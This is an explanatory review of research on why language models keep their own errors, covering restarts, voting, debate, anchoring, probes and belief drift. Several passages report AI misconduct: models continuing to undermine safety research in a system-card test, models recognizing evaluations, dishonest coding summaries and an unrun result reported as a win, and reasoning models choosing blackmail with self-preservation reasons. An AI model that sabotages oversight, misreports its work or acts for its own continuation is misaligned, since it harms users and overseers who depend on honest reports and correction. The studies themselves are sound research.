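| Failed beginnings, cut halfway | 52.9 | 49.6 | 65.2 |

Longer failed beginnings lowered every model's accuracy further, but the two models that had practiced on them declined more slowly throughout. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not have this benefit, since the model that trained on harder problems lost 16.9 points after a bad beginning, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model. This counts against the simplest form of the prediction that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs makes it rely on them less. A model seems to need practice on situations in which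 its earlier text is wrong.

However, practice on failed beginnings also made the models less inclined to follow good ones. In the even-chance version, the harm from a bad beginning shrank by 46% and the benefit of a good one by 40%. These similar reductions suggest that earlier text influenced the model less in general, not that the model became much better at judging it. The halfway version was more selective, with reductions of 73% and 39%. The researchers tested only one small model, and only on math.

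### Returning to an earlier step

Kim's model had to recover with the failed beginning still in its context. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the model have a failed part removed. At each step, the model can continue, give a final answer or select an earlier step to return to. If it returns, a program deletes everything after that step and inserts a short summary of the abandoned branch and why it failed. Without the summary, the model would have no record of the mistake and might repeat it.

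The model first learns from correct solutions. It then explores alternatives while a program checks each step, and the failed branches become examples of when to turn back and how far. The table compares this method with training on correct solutions alone, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters for the graph task and 4 billion for the others.

| Task | Untrained model (% solved) | Correct solutions only (% solved) | Failed branches included (% solved) |
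|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden graph | 0 | 3.8 | 76.5 |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 11 | 65 | 82 |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku, expert | 0 | 48 | 66 |
| Blocksworld | 0 | 29.4 | 50.4 |

The graph task is like a maze in which the model is given only the moves available from its current position. An available move can lead to a dead end several steps later. When the model backtracked after the full training, it returned to the point immediately before the first wrong move 47.7% of the time.

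In this task, the model finds out it has gone wrong when it reaches a dead end in the maze, so it has to learn where to return but does not have to find a fault in its own reasoning. The result is therefore weaker evidence about intrinsic self-correction. Going back explains less of the improvement on Blocksworld, where the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. With the new training, the model solved nearly 700 tasks that it did not solve with the other methods, but returning to an earlier step helped with only a little over 11% of them. Much of the remaining improvement may come from training on a wider range of situations.

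A model can also go back more often without solving more problems. The untrained model went back about 114 times per Blocksworld task and solved none. On Sudoku, tripling the training on failed branches made the returns more accurate but usually lowered the share of puzzles solved. Beresnev and colleagues conclude that learning to request a return is easier than learning when to abandon a branch and how to continue afterward.

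### Newer models

Some older conclusions no longer hold in general. Huang's 2023 finding that unaided review lowers accuracy does not apply to SCoRe or to the newer models in Stav's satisfiability tests. Current models also do not always continue from bad text in their own turns.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave each model a history where it already appeared to be undermining AI safety research, to see whether it would continue. Opus 5 actively continued in 2 of 1,482 cases, or 0.1%, and Opus 4.8 in 0.8%. Mythos 5, a more capable model than Opus 4.8, did so in 13.6%, so greater ability does not by itself prevent this. Developers train models to avoid misconduct, so a model that does well on this test might still continue from an ordinary wrong calculation. The institute also warns that the models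 can recognize its tests when asked to, so their behavior in real use may differ.

Newer Claude models are also better at noticing and admitting faults in their code. ActuIA's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports Anthropic's finding that the model, released in May 2026, was four times less likely than its predecessor to let defects in its own code go unnoticed. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that those models gave dishonest summaries of their coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. These figures measure whether a model notices or discloses problems, so they cannot be compared directly with the correction rates in Kumar's experiments.

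Opus 5 flagged the flaws in every one of Anthropic's tests of faulty data analysis, but people, not the model, had planted those flaws. There is also slight evidence that models are lenient toward related models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 rated records of unacceptable behavior 0.1 points out of 10 more favorably when told that a Claude model had produced them.

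Anthropic's staff found that Mythos 5.1 still often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, failed to verify important claims and repeated actions that were not working, though its weaknesses were milder than those of some earlier models. The repeated actions resemble the failed agent runs that Sinha's group examined.

A false claim can also persist when a model has the information to correct it. In one coding session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for a game and reported that one "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no way to run code. Anthropic used a tool to translate the model's internal activations at that point into text, which included the words "never actually ran it in the session". If the translation is accurate, the model had not mistaken its own claim for evidence. Training it to detect errors would then not be enough, because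 it would also have to learn to report them.

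## Starting afresh and arguing the opposite case

Without retraining the model, a user can either remove the faulty text and have the model start again, or keep the answer in view and ask for the case against it. Both remedies also help explain why errors persist. If an error persists only because the model is continuing its own text, removing that text should help, but if the model lacks the knowledge to do better, a fresh start will usually lead to another wrong answer.

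### Restarting before the error

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, looked for where failed reasoning traces went wrong. A thinking trap starts with a "wrong commitment", which they define as an erroneous assumption, unjustified leap or improper simplification that restricts later reasoning. They don't count minor arithmetic slips. In one geometry problem, the model assumed that the corners of a polygon lay on a circle. When it restarted from just before that step, it found the polygon's irregular shape and reached the right answer.

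Four reasoning models with 4 to 120 billion parameters attempted hard math problems. GLM-4.7, a language model that had the correct answers, then searched their reasoning traces for traps. It found traps in 89% of 484 failures, ranging from 93% for the smallest model to 80% for the largest.

The 89% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Most wrong solutions contain a first serious mistake that later steps depend on, and the prompt told GLM-4.7 to identify exactly one trap. Two people checked 100 of its labels and agreed with 93% of them. But GLM-4.7 labeled 406 traces with correct final answers as never escaping their trap.

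Better evidence comes from restarting the traces at different points. The table shows how often the new continuation reached the right answer, in percent.

| Model | Restart before the trap | Restart at a later self-check | Restart at a random point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.9 | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 16.5 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.5 | 6.7 | 4.3 |

Restarting before the trap worked best for all three models. This suggests that an early mistake does harm as long as it stays in the context, even when the model is about to check its work. Length may explain some of the difference, because the old text and the continuation shared a limit of 32,000 tokens and later restarts left less room. Still, more than four in five restarts before the trap failed, which suggests that the models often could not solve these problems even without the mistake.

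To use restarts without an answer key, Chen and colleagues trained a small model to read a trace and predict where the trap was and how likely the reasoning model was to escape it. If the predicted chance was at least 60%, the trace continued unchanged. Otherwise, a program deleted everything from the trap onward and had the reasoning model try again. When the predicted chance was 10% or less, the program also made the sampling more random or added an instruction to rethink the problem. The next table gives average percentage accuracy on five math and science tests.

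| Model | Ordinary attempts | With restarts | Extra tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.9 | 50.6 | 33 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 64.5 | 69.1 | 29 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.0 | 68.5 | 39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.6 | 79.2 | 20 |

The largest model lost 1.4 points. Chen and colleagues attribute this to poorly placed restarts that discarded nearly correct work. The small model detected 99% of the traps in Qwen3-4B's traces but only 56% of those in GPT-OSS-120B's. It identified the exact starting point of 29% of the traps it detected.

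Restarting too often can also lower accuracy. On four of the tests, GPT-OSS-20B averaged about 71.5% without restarts, 73.9% with selective restarts and 69.1% when it restarted at every detected trap.

The researchers compared restarts with the average accuracy of four separate attempts, but did not test a majority vote among them. Voting might have been a better use of the extra tokens.

### Voting and debate

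In majority voting, a model answers the same question several times, and the most common answer becomes the final one. Each run has a separate context, so it can't anchor on another run's answer. In a debate, copies of the model read one another's answers and can revise their own.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods using GPT-3.5 on the full GSM8K test. Each debate used three copies of the model and ran for up to two rounds after the first answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

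| Responses per problem | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5 | – |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 |

Debate and voting both did better than a single response, which was right 76.7% of the time. But debate with nine responses did barely better than a vote among three. One likely reason is that a copy of the model that adopts another's answer no longer adds an independent vote.

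Debate can be more useful between different models, because one may have knowledge the other lacks. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 debated questions about cause and effect, and DeepSeek-R1, the less accurate of the two, benefited more often from having its confident mistakes corrected. But high confidence after a debate is weak evidence that an answer is right, because the models did not become less confident when they defended their answers and often became more confident when they changed them.

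Voting also has a limit that more runs cannot remove. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of nine independent runs is right with probability p. The majority is right with probability

Σ C(9, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 5 to 9,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs are right. If p is 60%, the majority is right 73% of the time. If p is 40%, it is right only 27% of the time. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split. But voting still fails when most runs make the same mistake.

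A model's average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of its two-option questions and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. Taking the majority answer from nine runs raises accuracy on the first half to 99.9% but lowers it to 9.9% on the second, because the runs share the same misconceptions even though their contexts are separate. The average falls to 55%.

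Independent runs can also help find mistakes, but majority voting works less well for this task. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had several models separately list the faulty steps in human-labeled solutions to competition math problems. The models seldom named the same steps, so a majority vote found only 38% to 63% of the faulty ones.

Combining the lists worked better. The researchers scored each method from 0 to 100, rewarding it for finding faulty steps and leaving correct ones alone. Three separate readings by GPT-OSS-120B, followed by a discussion of the findings, scored 82.3, compared with 69.3 for the best single reading. Across the groups of models, pooling the lists alone gave most of the benefit. A model that misses a fault in one reading may therefore be able to find it in another.

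### Checking without the draft in view

A model can also check a draft in a fresh context. *Meta-Prompting* (2024) uses the term "fresh eyes" for checks by simulated experts whose prompts don't include the full history. Chain-of-Verification (Dhuliawala et al., 2023) applies a similar idea to individual facts. In one version, the model answers each check question in a separate prompt without the draft.

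Suppose a model's draft lists a politician among people born in New York, and the model then answers "Where was she born?" without seeing that claim. It can't copy the claim, but if it has learned the wrong birthplace, it will probably repeat the error. Zhang's snowballing experiment suggests that such checks can still catch many errors.

Wang and colleagues tested whether reports from other models could improve a second attempt. Nemotron 3 Super attempted each of the 30 problems from AIME 2026 64 times and was right in 80.0% of the 1,920 attempts. Four other models together reviewed every trace and reported faults in 372 of the 384 traces with wrong answers, but also in 505 traces with right answers.

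Nemotron then received each of these 877 traces again and had to solve the problem from scratch. One version only identified the faulty steps, while the other also described each fault and its severity.

| Outcome | Fault locations only | Locations and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers after the retry | 71.2% | 76.2% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 146 of 372 | 181 of 372 |
| Right answers made wrong | 27 of 505 | 18 of 505 |

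Before the retry, 57.6% of these traces had correct answers. Some of the improvement probably came from simply trying again, because the reviewers had selected a group with an unusually high share of wrong answers. The researchers didn't test a retry without feedback, so it is unclear how much the fault locations helped. The descriptions did help, but some included the correct value, so this was external feedback rather than self-correction.

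The most common fault in the reports, at 27% of the total, was long reasoning from a false premise that Nemotron never corrected. This supports Chen's account of thinking traps, although no human verified the reports.

### Considering the opposite in people

In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting it deters murder and one suggesting it does not. People tend to find the study that supports their own view more convincing. Telling participants to be fair and unbiased did not correct this. They were less biased when told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had favored the other side.

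In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer applied the idea of arguing the opposite case to anchoring. Car experts heard a high or low figure for a used car and then estimated its value. The figure influenced them less when they first gave reasons why it might be inappropriate.

According to the theory of selective accessibility, an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. Huang, Bie and colleagues suggest that this theory may partly apply to language models. Considering the opposite should then help when someone already knows relevant contrary facts but hasn't thought of them, though it cannot supply facts that the person or model lacks.

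The technique can also improve estimates. *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) describes an experiment by Herzog and Hertwig in which people considered why their first estimate might be wrong before making a second. Combining the two estimates improved accuracy about ten times as much as it did when people simply made a second estimate.

### Asking models for the opposite case

Hills tried the follow-up question "Could you be wrong?" on GPT-4o. In one test, the model first answered a medical question about a fictional organ as if the organ were real. After the follow-up, it pointed out that the disease in the question appeared to be fictional. In another, it first described the theory that too much choice makes people less satisfied, but left out a review of 50 experiments that found an average effect of almost zero. The follow-up led it to mention the controversy.

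These examples show that the model could produce relevant objections missing from its first answer. Hills repeated each test more than ten times with similar results, but did not measure how often the question leads a model to abandon a right answer. Laban's FlipFlop experiment showed that this risk is real.

General instructions have not been enough to counter anchoring. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o questions with high or low hints, such as a prediction of 60°F or 76°F for the temperature in Ottawa. Asking the models to reason step by step, reflect or ignore the hint did not sufficiently reduce its influence. Lou and Sun recommend giving the model information from several angles, so that no single hint dominates. However, some of their hints were useful evidence, so it was reasonable for them to affect the answers.

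More information does not always reduce anchoring. When Huang, Bie and colleagues gave two small models helpful background facts, the share of questions that showed anchoring rose from 34.7% to 50.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and stayed at 40% for Qwen2.5 7B.

A more specific instruction, to restate every number in the prompt before answering, may reduce anchoring. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on management decisions designed to reveal six biases. Allowing more thinking did not reliably reduce bias. The restating instruction reduced anchoring on all five anchoring questions, but with so few questions, the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

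The test provides little evidence about very long reasoning, because Claude used at most 620 thinking tokens on average and GPT-5.1 used about 117 regardless of the limit. It also does not directly test considering the opposite, because restating a number is different from arguing against it.

Asking for several estimates in one reply has not worked consistently. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for either one estimate or five weighted ones, and the effects varied by model and task. In a later experiment, asking for weights raised the average error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points. The five estimates are not independent, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context.

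In the rule-guessing game of Jhaveri and colleagues, the prompt to test opposites had clearer benefits for reasoning models. One likely reason is that each test gives the model new information from outside, unlike an argument it writes itself.

### Losing right answers to a counterargument

A model may be persuaded by its own convincing argument for a wrong answer. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Flips?*, using 2,052 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They had each of seven models, with reasoning modes off, write arguments for the wrong options. The same model then answered the question in a fresh context. If it was right, they showed it one of these arguments and had it answer again.

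Models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. The table gives the rates for five of the models, with and without a note that the model itself had written the argument in an earlier session.

| Model | Changed a right answer, no author given (%) | Changed a right answer, told it was its own argument (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3 | 83.0 |
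| GPT-5.1 | 23.4 | 30.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5 | 20.3 |

Longer arguments made little difference on average. One-sentence arguments changed 48.4% of answers and ten-sentence arguments changed 50.2%, although longer arguments changed noticeably more of the two smaller Qwen models' answers.

Labeling the argument as the model's own raised the rate for all seven models, by 7.1 points on average. This resembles Kumaran's finding that a visible answer had more influence when Gemma took it to be its own. But according to the note, the model had written the argument when asked the same question. This implied that it had once reached a different answer, which alone could be a reason for doubt.

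The correct answers lost can easily outnumber the wrong answers fixed. GPT-5.1 got at least 89% of the questions right at first. Losing 23.4% of those answers would lower its accuracy by about 21 percentage points, while correcting every wrong answer would raise it by at most 11. The experiment did not test the fairer method of asking for arguments on both sides and then comparing them.

### When the question itself is biased

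Starting afresh cannot remove a bias in the question, because each new run receives the same slanted wording. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, reworded factual questions to favor one side. For example, "What evidence supports the view that MSG is harmful to humans in small doses?" encourages a different answer than a neutral question about the same evidence would.

Their method, MoLaCE, also steers the model, as Tsui did, but uses a direction calculated from questions with opposite slants. It runs seven versions of the model, steered by different amounts toward one side or the other, and combines their predictions for each token. Each version's weight depends on how closely the question's activations match the steering direction. Despite the paper's title, the versions do not exchange arguments.

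The table shows the percentage of questions that each of three small models answered correctly under all three wordings, one original and two slanted. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions.

| Model | TruthfulQA, model alone | TruthfulQA, debate | TruthfulQA, MoLaCE | MMLU, model alone | MMLU, debate | MMLU, MoLaCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 20.8 | 0.2 | 23.0 | 34.0 | 29.2 | 54.3 |
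| Mistral 7B | 29.9 | 12.1 | 59.1 | 43.2 | 38.6 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.4 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 59.0 | 42.3 | 49.9 |

Debate among copies of the same model lowered all six scores, as one would expect if the copies shared a bias and reinforced it. Debate did less harm on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where two of the three models improved slightly.

MoLaCE raised five of the six scores but lowered Llama's MMLU score from 59.0% to 49.9%, even though Llama became more accurate on each wording taken separately. Llama's answers therefore depended more on how the question was worded.

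## Comparing the cases: inability, habit or commitment to a conclusion

Some wrong answers disappear when a model starts over, others return in every new run, and some disappear after a single added word. One cause is unlikely to explain all these cases, so it helps to compare what several explanations predict.

### Five explanations

The model may be unable to detect the error. If so, it should also miss the same error in a fresh context, in a user's message or in another model's work, and a cue such as "Wait" should help little.

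A model may treat its own text as evidence, as in Ortega's theory of self-delusion. If so, its confidence in an answer should rise just because the answer is in the context. The rise should disappear when researchers hide the answer or attribute it to a source the model gives less weight.

Failed self-correction could instead be a learned habit. If the training data contained few corrections, a model may be able to correct an error but rarely do so. A short cue or a little training should then produce corrections on many subjects, and models trained on reasoning traces with many corrections should have little trouble correcting themselves.

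Keeping an answer can also be reasonable. A model may doubt its answer but have no better one, so the answer is still its best estimate. In that case, its confidence should match its accuracy, and hiding the answer from the model should not change what it answers next, except by chance.

Finally, the model may be disposed to protect the conclusion. Besides leaving errors uncorrected, it would then discount good evidence against the conclusion, and if one supporting argument failed, it would find another.

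These explanations can combine. A model may give a wrong answer because it lacks the relevant knowledge, and then give that answer too much weight because it is already in the context.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What the researchers varied | What happened | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's unaided review | Whether an answer key stopped the review | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gained accuracy with the key and lost it without | Inability |
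| Kumaran's hidden answers | Whether the model saw its first answer | Gemma 3 12B changed 13.1% of visible answers and 32.5% of hidden ones | Own text as evidence, habit, protection |
| Tsui's blind spot | Whose turn contained the error | The blind spot averaged 64.5%, and "Wait" removed most of it | Habit, own text as evidence |
| Khullar's code ratings | Where the patch appeared | AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context and 0.89 in the turn that produced the patch | Own text as evidence, habit, protection |
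| Yang's planted beginnings | The kind of passage planted | Models recognized irrelevant passages but followed them, and often could not recognize incorrect ones | Habit for irrelevant passages, inability for incorrect ones |
| Kang's reflections | The share of corrective traces in training | Llama's rate of correction stayed near 5% | Inability, best estimate |
| Jhaveri's guessing game | Whether the prompt encouraged wider tests | Reasoning models found 56% of the rules instead of 42% | Habit |
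| Snowballing claims | Whether the model judged its claims in a new conversation | GPT-4 recognized 87% of its false claims | Own text as evidence, habit, protection |
| Sinha's running total | The share of wrong totals in the history | More errors led to further errors, except with thinking on | Own text as evidence, habit |
| Chen's thinking traps | Where the trace restarted | Qwen3-4B succeeded 13.9% of the time from before the trap and 4.7% from a random point | Inability for most failures, own text as evidence or habit for the rest |
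| SCoRe | Whether training rewarded useful revisions | Review of MATH answers went from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4 | Habit, here of changing right answers too readily |

Inability fits most of the failures on hard problems, but not the case in which GPT-4 rejected its own false claims in a new conversation. In three rows of the table, the model may be protecting its conclusion, but the simpler explanation that it treats its own text as evidence fits equally well.

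Other results are hard to explain if models are protecting their conclusions. In Laban's FlipFlop experiment, models often abandoned their answers when someone merely questioned them, and all the models in Nikeghbal's study abandoned some right answers after reading their own arguments for wrong ones. A strong disposition to defend conclusions should have prevented many of these changes.

### Is the answer just the best estimate?

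Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance but expects that more thought will raise the figure to 80%. The forecaster should say 80% now. For an ideal Bayesian reasoner, the expected change in belief, Δb, is therefore zero whatever the starting belief p:

E[Δb | b = p] = 0.

Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used it to test six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The models reasoned about forecasting questions, opinions from an online debating forum, and whether a conference would accept a research paper. GPT-4o then rated the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1, and the researchers fitted the line

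Δb = M × b + c.

The slope M is 0 for an ideal reasoner. If M is 0.1, a belief of 80% moves up five percentage points more per step than a belief of 30% does.

When the models reasoned alone, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Prompting the models to think critically made little difference. Forecasts tended to be less accurate where M was further from zero.

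The best-estimate explanation therefore seems incomplete, although a positive M can also arise without flawed reasoning. A model may start cautiously and then express more of a view it already had. Random rating errors tend to lower M, because a starting belief rated too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower rating. The link between M and poor forecasts suggests that the reasoning was flawed, but it comes from comparing sets of questions rather than individual questions.

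### When does thinking help?

Thinking removed the effect of earlier wrong totals in Sinha's task and most of the blind spot in Tsui's. But reasoning models often failed to recover from the beginnings Yang planted in their reasoning, and in Kang's study their reflections seldom corrected an answer. More reasoning also did not consistently reduce the bias in the ratings Khullar studied.

One possible rule is that thinking helps when the error lies outside the current trace, because the model can then work the problem out again in text that doesn't contain the error. An error inside the trace affects everything that follows it.

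The rule fails in both directions. Von Recum and colleagues inserted errors into the traces of nine reasoning models, which mostly recovered. EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps with the model's own reasoning between them. In Khullar's test, the code could be in an earlier turn, outside the current trace. That test of thinking covered only one model, but reasoning models also did no better than other models in Laban's multi-turn conversations.

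Thinking also helps models find someone else's mistakes much more on some tasks than on others. Von Recum and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-30B on the faulty puzzle solutions that Tyen's group collected. In word sorting, the thinking version found the first mistake in 50.8% of the solutions and the ordinary version in 2.8%. On arithmetic and object tracking, the two versions differed by less than one percentage point.

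A better rule may be that thinking helps when the model redoes the work from sound material and can do it correctly. In Sinha's task, a thinking model could plausibly add up all the numbers again. DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100 additions in one turn, while V3 failed at even four without written reasoning. The models in Von Recum's study had all solved the problems before, and their traces usually still began correctly.

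Yang's models could also often solve the question they were given, but after an irrelevant beginning they seldom returned to it. In Kang's study, the models rechecked their work on the AIME problems but often lacked the ability to correct it. For a rating like the one in Khullar's test, a model can refer to the existing patch without working out the solution again.

Another of von Recum's experiments supports the role of ability. The researchers altered traces and had different models continue them, and success depended far more on which model continued the trace than on which had started it. QwQ-32B solved 99.3% of the problems from its own traces and 97.1% from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The small model solved 65.3% from its own traces and 67.1% from QwQ's.

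The revised rule was fitted to already known results. A proper test would keep the error in the same place and vary only whether the model could recalculate and whether it did.

### Reading correctness from internal activity

A model's activations may contain information that is missing from its text. Researchers look for this information by training a probe, a small program that learns from labeled examples to predict something from activations, such as whether an answer is right.

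Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether the intermediate answers of six reasoning models were correct. For the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Llama model, AUROC was 0.84 on MATH problems but 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on GSM8K reached 0.80 on MATH but only 0.56, close to chance, on the puzzles. The probes could partly predict correctness before the model had written the answer.

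The researchers then ended each trace as soon as the probe gave an answer at least an 85% chance of being right. On MATH, this used about 24% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. They conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but don't use this information well. The experiment shows that models check unnecessarily after reaching right answers, but not that they keep wrong answers when their activations indicate those answers are wrong.

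A probe might also detect difficult questions instead of wrong answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controls for difficulty and finds that activations from early in the reasoning then add little to predictions across questions. They still help to separate two answers to the same question, where difficulty is the same. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) calls the signal "less settled than its headline results suggest" and warns that a probe trained on questions alone may not work when the prompt includes a source passage.

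Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, linked such signals to a model's review of its own answers. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged whether each answer was right, and then answered again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model always gave its most probable answer, so the gain did not come from random sampling.

Gemma approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. It changed about half of the wrong answers, and roughly a third of those changes gave the correct answer. It approved answers less often when it had not given them itself. But its own wrong answers were the ones it had rated most probable, so their plausibility may explain some of the difference.

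A probe on the line break after each answer predicted which wrong answers Gemma would approve, with an AUROC of 0.958. The best prediction from outward signs, such as stated confidence, reached 0.715. The probe also weakly predicted which changes would succeed (0.614), while the outward signs did not (0.475).

To test whether the model used this signal, the researchers corrupted its internal representation of the answer, which almost eliminated its ability to detect errors. Restoring the original activations at the line break brought back about 74% of that ability. Restoring them at two later positions brought back none, even though probes could predict the verdict from those positions too. A signal that probes can detect may therefore have no effect on the model's behavior.

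If a model's activations encode that an answer is wrong and the model keeps it anyway, a lack of information doesn't fully explain the failure. But training may never have connected that signal to a correction, so this alone doesn't show commitment to the answer. Evidence of commitment would require a mechanism that suppresses the signal because of what the answer claims. Tsui's steering direction comes closest, since subtracting it led to more corrections, but it encodes whose turn the text is in, not what the text claims.

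The probe in the Gemma study cannot show whether the model approves errors through inability, habit or commitment to a conclusion, because the researchers trained it to predict the model's verdict, not the correct verdict. Its success means that the errors Gemma approves differ internally from those it rejects. We would expect this difference if Gemma had failed to detect the errors it approved.

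### Decisions readable before the reasoning

A conclusion could also shape the reasoning from the start. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decided whether to use a software tool. Probes predicted the decision before the first word of reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9 on both sets of tasks.

The researchers then steered the models toward the opposite decision. At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions in thinking mode, while steering in an unrelated direction reversed none. The reasoning often supported the new choice. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music. After steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

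This looks like rationalization, but the steering continued while the model wrote, so it may have changed the reasoning directly. The models also argued for or against using a tool depending on which decision the researchers steered them toward, which does not suggest that they were committed to either.

*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a different pattern in a model that decides whether to intervene. Without reasoning, a probe could predict the decision immediately, with an AUROC of 0.997. With reasoning, the probe did little better than a prediction from the text alone for most of the trace, and its AUROC then rose to 0.976 at the end. Reasoning models therefore do not always decide before they reason.

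### Learned objectives and how to detect one

Training searches for model parameters that improve a score, but the resulting model need not pursue any goal itself. An image classifier, for example, does no searching of its own. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues considered trained models that do search for ways to meet an objective. They call such a model a mesa-optimizer and the training algorithm the base optimizer. A mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one used in training, and making the two agree is the problem of inner alignment.

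A model could in principle learn the goal of making its earlier statements turn out right. Unlike a model acting from habit, it would choose whatever means served that goal. Three kinds of evidence would support the claim that a model has such a goal.

One sign of commitment to a conclusion is that a model persists more with some conclusions than with others when difficulty and evidence are equal. Most of the effects in the table appear with conclusions that hardly matter, such as the latitude of a city or the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. The higher Martingale scores for opinions are a possible exception, but opinions also differ from forecasts in the evidence available and in how people write about them.

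Dash, Reymond and colleagues, in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, tested whether models assigned one of eight personas favored conclusions that suited that persona. The prompt gives the model a reason to favor those conclusions, so the model may only be playing its assigned role. A general goal of defending any conclusion would not produce a preference for particular ones, so this test would not detect it.

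If a model kept finding new arguments for a conclusion after researchers blocked its earlier ones, that would be better evidence of a general goal. Macar and colleagues developed a suitable method. They remove a statement from a reasoning trace and remove it again whenever the idea returns. In scenarios where reasoning models chose blackmail, statements about self-preservation stopped returning after about one to four removals, and the models' decisions hardly changed.

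The decision thus stayed the same without one of its stated reasons. This could happen if the model was committed to the decision and had other arguments for it, or if the reason had never mattered, which is how Macar and colleagues interpret the result. None of the experiments in the table blocked every argument for a wrong answer. When models failed repeatedly, they often repeated themselves instead of finding a new defense, as o4-mini did with its lily-pad riddle.

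One-sided reasoning may not require a search for arguments. In another of Macar's experiments, a 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model received hints toward wrong answers. As the researchers moved more of its reasoning to a prompt without the hint, the share of answers matching the hint usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. The argument had become biased through many small shifts. The word "Wait" also appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint.

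The remaining test is whether the behavior persists in a new conversation, as it should if it comes from a goal stored in the model's parameters. The bias in Khullar's ratings largely depended on the earlier context. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Models were also much less likely to stand by snowballed claims in new conversations.

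Some wrong answers do recur in new conversations, just as most runs in a majority vote sometimes make the same mistake. But inability would also produce this pattern, so researchers would have to show that the model could detect the error. Even then, comparing separate conversations would miss a narrower goal of staying consistent within one conversation, because a new conversation contains no earlier answer to stay consistent with.

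### Is this motivated reasoning?

*Motivated Reasoning*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses the term for mental processes that lead to desired conclusions whether or not they are true. The case for applying the term to models rests on a visible pattern in which the conclusion comes first and the reasoning is built to fit it. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) uses the term in studying how to detect rationalization from a model's activations before and after it reasons. Researchers can use the term this way without assuming that a model has feelings about the answer.

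The objection is that most of these experiments involve nothing comparable to a desire. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) describes models that learn, during reinforcement learning, to justify behavior that contradicts their stated principles, and there the reward supplies a motive. A model gains no such reward from a wrong latitude, so Nickerson's category of unmotivated bias seems to fit better.

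The forum post *Ideologies embed taboos against common knowledge formation* includes a summary, written by Claude, that makes a related objection. In one example, ChatGPT worked through official data and concluded that chicken could be safe at 145°F if held there long enough, but in later replies it kept drifting back toward the standard 165°F. The summary calls this a failure of propagation, in which a model derives a conclusion but does not use it as a premise in later reasoning. Someone defending a belief would probably argue against the new conclusion, which the models mostly did not do.

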